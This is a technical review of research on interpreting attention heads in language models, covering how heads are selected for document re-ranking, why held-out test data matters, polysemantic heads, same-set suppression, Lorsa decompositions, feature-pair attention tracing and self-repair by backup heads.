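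The overlap is still far greater than chance, since two random sets of 32 from Llama's 1,024 heads would share one head on average. The rules' selections also overlap more further down the list. Of the top 32 CoRe heads, 27 are also among the top 32 QRHeads and 16 are among the top 32 needle-test heads. The rules thus select many of the same heads but rank different ones first, and most of these methods use only the first eight or 16.

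The two papers don't seem to have found the same sets of heads either. If CoRe's top 32 heads share 27 with QRHead and 16 with the needle test, then at least 11 must be in all three sets, but Zhang and colleagues found only eight in common between QRHead and the original retrieval heads. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues chose the QRHeads in that comparison using questions about long chat histories, while Tran and colleagues used Natural Questions.

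Repeating one rule on similar data gives much steadier results. Zhang and colleagues applied QRHead to three separate samples of 128 questions. In Llama, any two of the resulting sets of 64 heads shared at least 51. The BEIR scores were between 49.7 and 49.9. When Tran and colleagues replaced their questions with biomedical, financial or fact-checking data, at least six of the eight CoRe heads stayed the same.

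Tran and colleagues also prove that their selection is stable, but the proof doesn't help much here. If $\Delta$ is the gap in true average score between the last head selected and the first one left out, then $N$ examples identify the right set among $|H|$ heads with a probability of at least

$$1-2|H|\exp\!\left(-\frac{N\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

With 1,024 heads and 1,000 examples, the formula's guarantee is above zero only if the gap between the eighth and ninth heads is at least 0.12. The measured gaps were 0.0004 to 0.006. Even with a gap of 0.006, it would take over 400,000 examples for the formula to guarantee anything. The repeated selections are better evidence, because they show that the heads selected from two samples usually differ by one, and that the replacement gives scores similar to those of the head it replaces.

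The best heads also depend on which tokens the attention comes from. *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) has a model write out its reasoning about the candidates, then uses only two heads to rank them by the attention from that reasoning instead of from the question. In Qwen3 4B, switching from the question to the reasoning changed one of the two selected heads and raised the average nDCG over nine datasets from 76.1 to 77.5 without any training.

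Training the models for ranking raised the score to 82.2. This made them better search tools, but it also taught them to put attention on relevant text, so their attention can't explain how the original models worked.

### What happens when the selected heads are removed

The evidence so far shows that selected heads attend to relevant documents. To test whether a model depends on them, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 QRHeads in Llama 3.1 8B, about 3% of the total, and ran the needle test. The model failed almost completely. Masking the top 32 original retrieval heads hurt performance much less, even though the needle test had been used to identify them.

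This result is causal evidence that the model depends on at least some of the QRHeads to retrieve a fact. It is also a fair test of the selection, because the heads were chosen using 70 questions about chat histories, not the needle test. But it concerns the 32 heads as a group, and doesn't show that a document that gets twice as much attention from them has twice as much effect on the answer, or any effect. Measuring that effect requires masking documents, as AT2 does.

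In a second removal experiment, Tran and colleagues removed the last half of Llama's layers and found that the CoRe heads ranked documents about as well as before. This is expected, because all eight heads are in the first half of the model and later layers can't affect attention in earlier ones. The result is useful for saving computation, but it doesn't show that the later layers are unimportant when the model writes an answer.

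Better retrieval also improves answers only slightly. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used attention to pick ten parts of a long chat history, then asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer a question from those parts alone. Using QRHeads instead of all heads raised the share of relevant parts found from 85.3% to 91.8%, but answer accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.2%.

### Why the test data must be separate

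With 1,024 heads to choose from, some will look good by luck. If every head picked the relevant document from a pair by chance, a typical head would get ten out of 20 queries right. But if the heads' guesses were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of the 1,024 got 17 or more right. Anyone who selected that head and reported its score on the same 20 queries would claim an accuracy of at least 85%. On new queries, the head's accuracy would be about 50%.

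Choosing a set of heads makes the problem worse, because there are far more sets than heads. RouteHead selects up to eight heads from a pool of 64, which allows over five billion sets, so for a single query its search can often find one that ranks the documents well by chance. This is acceptable for producing training labels, as long as the final test uses other queries.

The re-ranking studies mostly take this precaution. Zhang and colleagues did not test on the questions they had used to select heads. Tran and colleagues selected heads and set the temperature on training questions, then tested on other data. The peaks at four and nine heads are less reliable because they come from comparing many set sizes on the test questions. Anyone using the best size would need to confirm it on new data.

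Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) took the same precaution in *Counting on Thinking*, a study of how models gather evidence. Their models saw a sequence of letters, one per conversation turn, and had to decide which of two target letters had appeared more often. The researchers wanted to know which letters the models attended to when answering. They didn't average all the heads, because that would have mixed attention to the letters with attention that serves other functions.

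They split the conversations in half. In one half, they ranked the heads by their attention to the letters and kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of this attention. They then measured that set's attention in the other half, and repeated the process with the halves swapped. In a version with ten games per conversation, this left 15 heads for each Qwen model and 17 for each Gemma model, out of all the heads in the five recorded layers.

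Measuring the selected heads on separate data removes the effect of luck, but not of the selection criterion. Heads chosen for attending to letters will also attend to letters in new conversations, so they can't show whether letters get much of the model's attention overall. To answer that question, Xue and colleagues used all the recorded heads and found that the current game's letters received only 4.5% of the attention in the early games and 3.8% in the late ones.

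Even carefully selected heads were misleading about which letters mattered. Xue and colleagues estimated each letter's influence by regressing the model's final preference on the letters at each position. When models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence. When they reasoned in writing first, all the letters had nearly equal influence. Yet in both cases, the selected heads attended from the answer mostly to the first and last letters.

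The models' written reasoning suggests why. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the model went back through the letters and wrote running counts, and the final answer attended partly to those counts. A letter in the middle of the sequence could therefore affect the answer through a count written later. An explanation based only on the answer's attention to the original letters would miss this indirect effect, whichever heads it used.

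## Is a single head the right unit of explanation?

Averaging, weighting, selecting and separately displaying heads all treat the head as the smallest unit of explanation. But a head may do several unrelated things, so a label that fits it on one text may be wrong on another. Several heads may also share a job, in which case no single head's map shows all of it.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined four attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic's HeadVis tool shows a head's attention across a broad sample of text, because a head often behaves differently there than on the few prompts researchers first used to study it. One head was easy to interpret, and the other three were harder. The easy one continued repeated patterns, but matched them by rhyme. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", which helped the model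 predict another line break.

### One head with three jobs

Earlier research had described one early-layer head as a line-width head. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model work out how long the current line is. Luger and colleagues found two other behaviours in the same head on ordinary text. When the tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" back to "1". When the tokenizer splits a long word, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", the head attends from the second piece back to the first. These three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at.

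A head can process different tokens in similar ways, so three kinds of text needn't mean three behaviours. To check, the researchers took the pairs of tokens that produced the head's largest outputs and collected the queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to each set. The years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs.

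The clusters support the view that the head is *polysemantic*, meaning that it has several unrelated behaviours. They don't prove it, because vectors can differ in ways that have no effect on attention. A more direct test would be to replace the head with three new ones, each limited to one behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't run it.

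Their description of the year behaviour was also incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns had shown no sign of this cut-off.

A model can keep a polysemantic head's functions separate because the head's output is a vector with many dimensions. The head can write information about years in one direction and about line width in another, and later layers can read them separately. A heat map can't show this separation because each attention weight is a single number.

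Treating a head as one unit may do little harm when explaining a single prediction, because one row of the head's attention matrix will usually reflect one behaviour. The problem is greater when a conclusion about the head has to hold for many texts. For example, a single AT2 coefficient would have to suit the head's behaviour on years, split words and line breaks.

### One job that looks like many

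Another head seemed to specialise in multiple-choice questions, where it attended to the correct answer. Yet its strongest examples in ordinary text included a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. This time the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, so the clustering method didn't help.

Luger and colleagues used *features*, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as "correct answer". Researchers find them by training a separate network to rebuild the model's vectors from a small number of active features. In each example, the head attended from a place where the model was about to produce some content to a place where that content was marked as relevant, and copied it. But the features were different each time. The query feature for multiple-choice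 answers, for instance, never appeared with the key feature for sentiment.

This could mean one general behaviour or many narrow ones with the same form. To find out, they passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and checked which other features ended up close to it. Features that were nearly perpendicular in the model's own vectors ended up close together, and all of them marked some kind of relevant content. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

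Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, helping the model repeat earlier material by finding what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples this way and their description is too loose to test against every text. Still, the two heads show that the number of kinds of text a head responds to is a poor measure of how many functions it has.

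### A head that attends to what doesn't belong

The last head, from the middle layers, attended mostly between places, people and sports teams, but it did not consistently link teams to their players. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In a sentence written as a test, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

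Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Choosing a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

The head's queries and keys suggest how this works. With the averages subtracted, the mean cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys for its own cities was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. Before the head applied its query and key matrices, the similarity between countries and their own cities was +0.17, so the matrices reverse the association. The head gives low scores to the matching cities, which leaves a larger share of attention for the foreign city, so it doesn't have to detect the foreign city directly.

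Someone reading a heat map would probably infer the opposite, that the highlighted city was the one connected with the country. Luger and colleagues call the mechanism *same-set suppression* and think it is only part of what the head does. Many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text didn't clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

### The word "a" and the trip to Zambia

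One of the puzzling examples was a passage about a trip to Zambia that mentioned Ivory Coast once. At "Ivory", the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which has no obvious connection with either country.

The explanation involves an earlier head. The passage had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit organisation. The earlier head attended from "a" to that name and wrote features for Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head then compared the Ivory Coast features at "Ivory" with the Zambia features at "a", which resembles detecting a country that doesn't belong.

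When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Substituting Lusaka, the Zambian capital, gave 0.10, while the other 51 African countries mostly gave much higher values, with a median of 0.27. This is good evidence that a match with Zambia suppresses the attention. But 0.27 is also far below 0.87, so being a different country explains only part of the original weight. The researchers inferred the earlier head's role from the features it wrote, and don't report removing those features from "a" to test it.

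The token a head attends to may therefore not be the source of the relevant content, which in this example came to "a" from another word. Looking at each head separately doesn't solve this, because the later head's map still highlights "a". An explainer has to follow the specific pair of heads that carried the information. Attention rollout is unlikely to pick out this pair, because it weights all pairs of heads equally.

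### One behaviour in several heads

The reverse problem is a behaviour that no single head contains. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. They trained the pieces so that any input needs only a few of them and the rest can be removed in any combination, even the most damaging one. Because they split the matrices of a whole layer at once, a piece can span several heads.

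In the layer studied most closely, one head was the clearest *previous-token head*, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. But this behaviour depended on one query piece and one key piece that were active on nearly every token and raised the scores of recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

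The same query piece also worked with a second key piece, which responded to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they directed attention to earlier boundaries in the text, again across most heads. The clearest previous-token head took part too, so it attended to the previous token and also shared this behaviour with its neighbours. By contrast, the pieces that linked "is" to an earlier "it" or "there" acted mainly in one head, with a smaller effect in a second.

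Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether the heads that attended to recent tokens were duplicates. For most pairs of heads, the directions they read from overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or less. This suggests that the heads pick up different information from the same recent tokens, though the researchers describe the evidence as weak.

Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. They know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. The previous-token behaviour doesn't qualify, because it is visible in individual heads. It also doesn't establish *attention superposition*, a term Bushnaq and colleagues use only for layers whose computations outnumber the heads they are spread across.

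### Replacing heads with smaller units

If heads are the wrong units, one response is to learn better ones. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a substitute for each attention layer that is trained to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. Lorsa replaces each layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 units in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000 units in Llama 3.1 8B.

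Each unit has an attention pattern, as a head does, but its output can point in only one direction. The value it takes from position $j$ is therefore a single number, $v_j$, and its activation at position $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Each term in the sum is one token's contribution to the unit, and it can be negative. At each position, only the most active units contribute to the layer's output, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama.

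He and colleagues recovered several known kinds of head this way, including ones that continue repeated phrases, move from one number to the next or attend to the first token as a sink. Many units were more specific than the original heads, such as one that continued repeated phrases only when the next word was "you".

The arithmetic units best illustrate what the method adds. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama carried information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. A heat map would highlight "36" without showing that the model combined a rough size with information about the last digit.

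The costs are considerable:

- The substitute has eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer. For Llama, that means 512 million per layer instead of 64 million.
- It is only an approximation. When He and colleagues compared ways of starting the training, about 11% of the variance in the original output remained unexplained even with the best one.
- The units aren't independent. Performance suffered when each had its own small query and key matrices, so groups of 64 units in Pythia and 128 in Llama share full-sized ones.
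- Most units are inactive, which wastes much of the computation.

Using finer units also brings back the problem of aggregation. With 128 active units in each of its 32 layers, Llama has 4,096 contributions to explain at every token, four times its number of heads.

Luger and colleagues raise a different objection. Copying a repeated word may be a single behaviour that works for any word, but a unit with only one output direction can't represent it. The method then has to split it across many units, such as separate ones for "you", surnames and abbreviations. Some of the apparent specialisation may therefore come from the design of the units.

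This also complicates the evidence on how often behaviours are spread over several heads. He and colleagues report in their main text that about 25% of units are spread over more than one head. In their appendix, they count how many heads are needed to account for 90% of a unit. About half of Pythia's units are mainly in one head, a quarter in two and a quarter in three or more, so by this count about half are spread over more than one head. The 25% may refer only to units that need at least three heads. Both figures describe the learned units, which may be fragments of larger behaviours.

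### Explaining attention with pairs of features

A second response keeps the original heads and asks why each one attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used the fact that a head's score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out constant terms and the part that the features fail to capture, it is

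$$\sum_{m,n} a_m\,b_n\; f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, f_n$$

where $a_m$ is the strength of feature $f_m$ at the attending position, and $b_n$ the strength of $f_n$ at the attended one. This is the method that connected "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a".

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The heads that retrieved "Sally" responded partly to names in general and partly to a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from these heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. An attention map would show the link from "Aunt" to "Sally", but not what made the heads attend there.

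In one example, they asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They found *concordance heads*, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and *discordance heads*, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two don't fit. The pair of features for yellow and banana raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while the pair for red and banana did the reverse. Strengthening a red feature and suppressing a yellow one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

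This example is also a strong argument for keeping heads separate. The model attends from the colour to "banana" whether the statement is true or false, but different heads do so in each case. If an explainer averaged the two groups of heads, a true statement and a false one could produce nearly the same map.

The method requires a large set of features, and it misses whatever they don't capture. Kamath and colleagues could see that "correct answer" features directed attention in a multiple-choice question, but they couldn't fully trace how the model had computed those features, because much of the input came from model activity that the set didn't capture.

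It also explains scores rather than attention weights. A token with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if its only competitor scores 0, but 5% if the competitor scores 5. A full explanation of the weight must cover the competitor too, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the most important competitors.

To change the model's prediction in the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that the remaining heads had been compensating for the change.

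### Backup heads

Such compensation is called *self-repair*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to estimate it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct answer, but removing it lowers the model's score by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3.

The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three *name-mover heads* copy the right name to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight *backup heads* compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

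Removing one head at a time can therefore understate the importance of both main and backup heads. Suppose the correct name leads by 3.0 in the intact model, by 2.7 without a main head, by 3.0 without its backup and by 0.5 without either. Removing only the main head lowers the lead by 0.3, and removing only the backup doesn't change it. But once the main head is gone, removing the backup lowers the lead by 2.2.

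Gong and colleagues use this difference to find backups. They remove the known main heads, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining head has grown. Given a documented backup and another head, both picked at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The main limitation is that someone has to identify the main heads first.

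Compensating heads work in different ways. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines two heads in GPT-2 small that normally lower the score of the correct name. Without the name-mover heads, these two attend to the name less and so lower its score less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads attend to the name more and raise its score. So removing a head can change where later heads attend, and an attention map of the intact model won't show those changes.

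"Backup" may also suggest too much, as though a head had been waiting to be needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier component's signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component always counteracts the earlier one. For example, a later component with an own contribution of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases, even though it looks like a dormant backup that switches on when the signal is removed.

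They tested this mainly on judging whether statements were true or false, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They chose components linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the line, all with negative slopes. The account is persuasive for those seven but leaves the other three unexplained. On either account, removing one head is a poor way to measure what that head was contributing.

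### Shared and spare heads in translation

Evidence from translation suggests that both flexible and redundant heads appear in several models. Translating "it" into German requires knowing the gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun may be in an earlier sentence. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) studies this and similar ambiguities in 50 scenarios, covering four models and translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

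The researchers forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the noun a pronoun refers to, and checked whether the model picked the right translation more often. Testing every head with every relation between words would have taken too much computation, so they used gradients to choose the most promising combinations, about 3% of them in most scenarios.

Every model had some *general-purpose* heads, which improved accuracy when directed to different kinds of word, in different languages and for different ambiguities. In EuroLLM 1.7B, forcing one such head to attend to the relevant noun raised accuracy on German pronouns from 83.1% to 86.1%. These heads need not be polysemantic, because a head that copies grammatical information from wherever it attends would help with many ambiguities while doing only one job, much like the answer-selection head in Claude. The experiment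 shows what a head can do when its attention is redirected, which may differ from what it normally does.

Other heads already attended strongly to a relevant word, and forcing them to attend more didn't help. For two of these heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, Maka and colleagues varied the attention from 1% to 99% and found no significant change in accuracy. They suggest that the model has redundant heads, and point to another head with a similar attention pattern. But they didn't suppress the similar heads together, so the unresponsive heads may have been doing something unrelated to the choice of translation.
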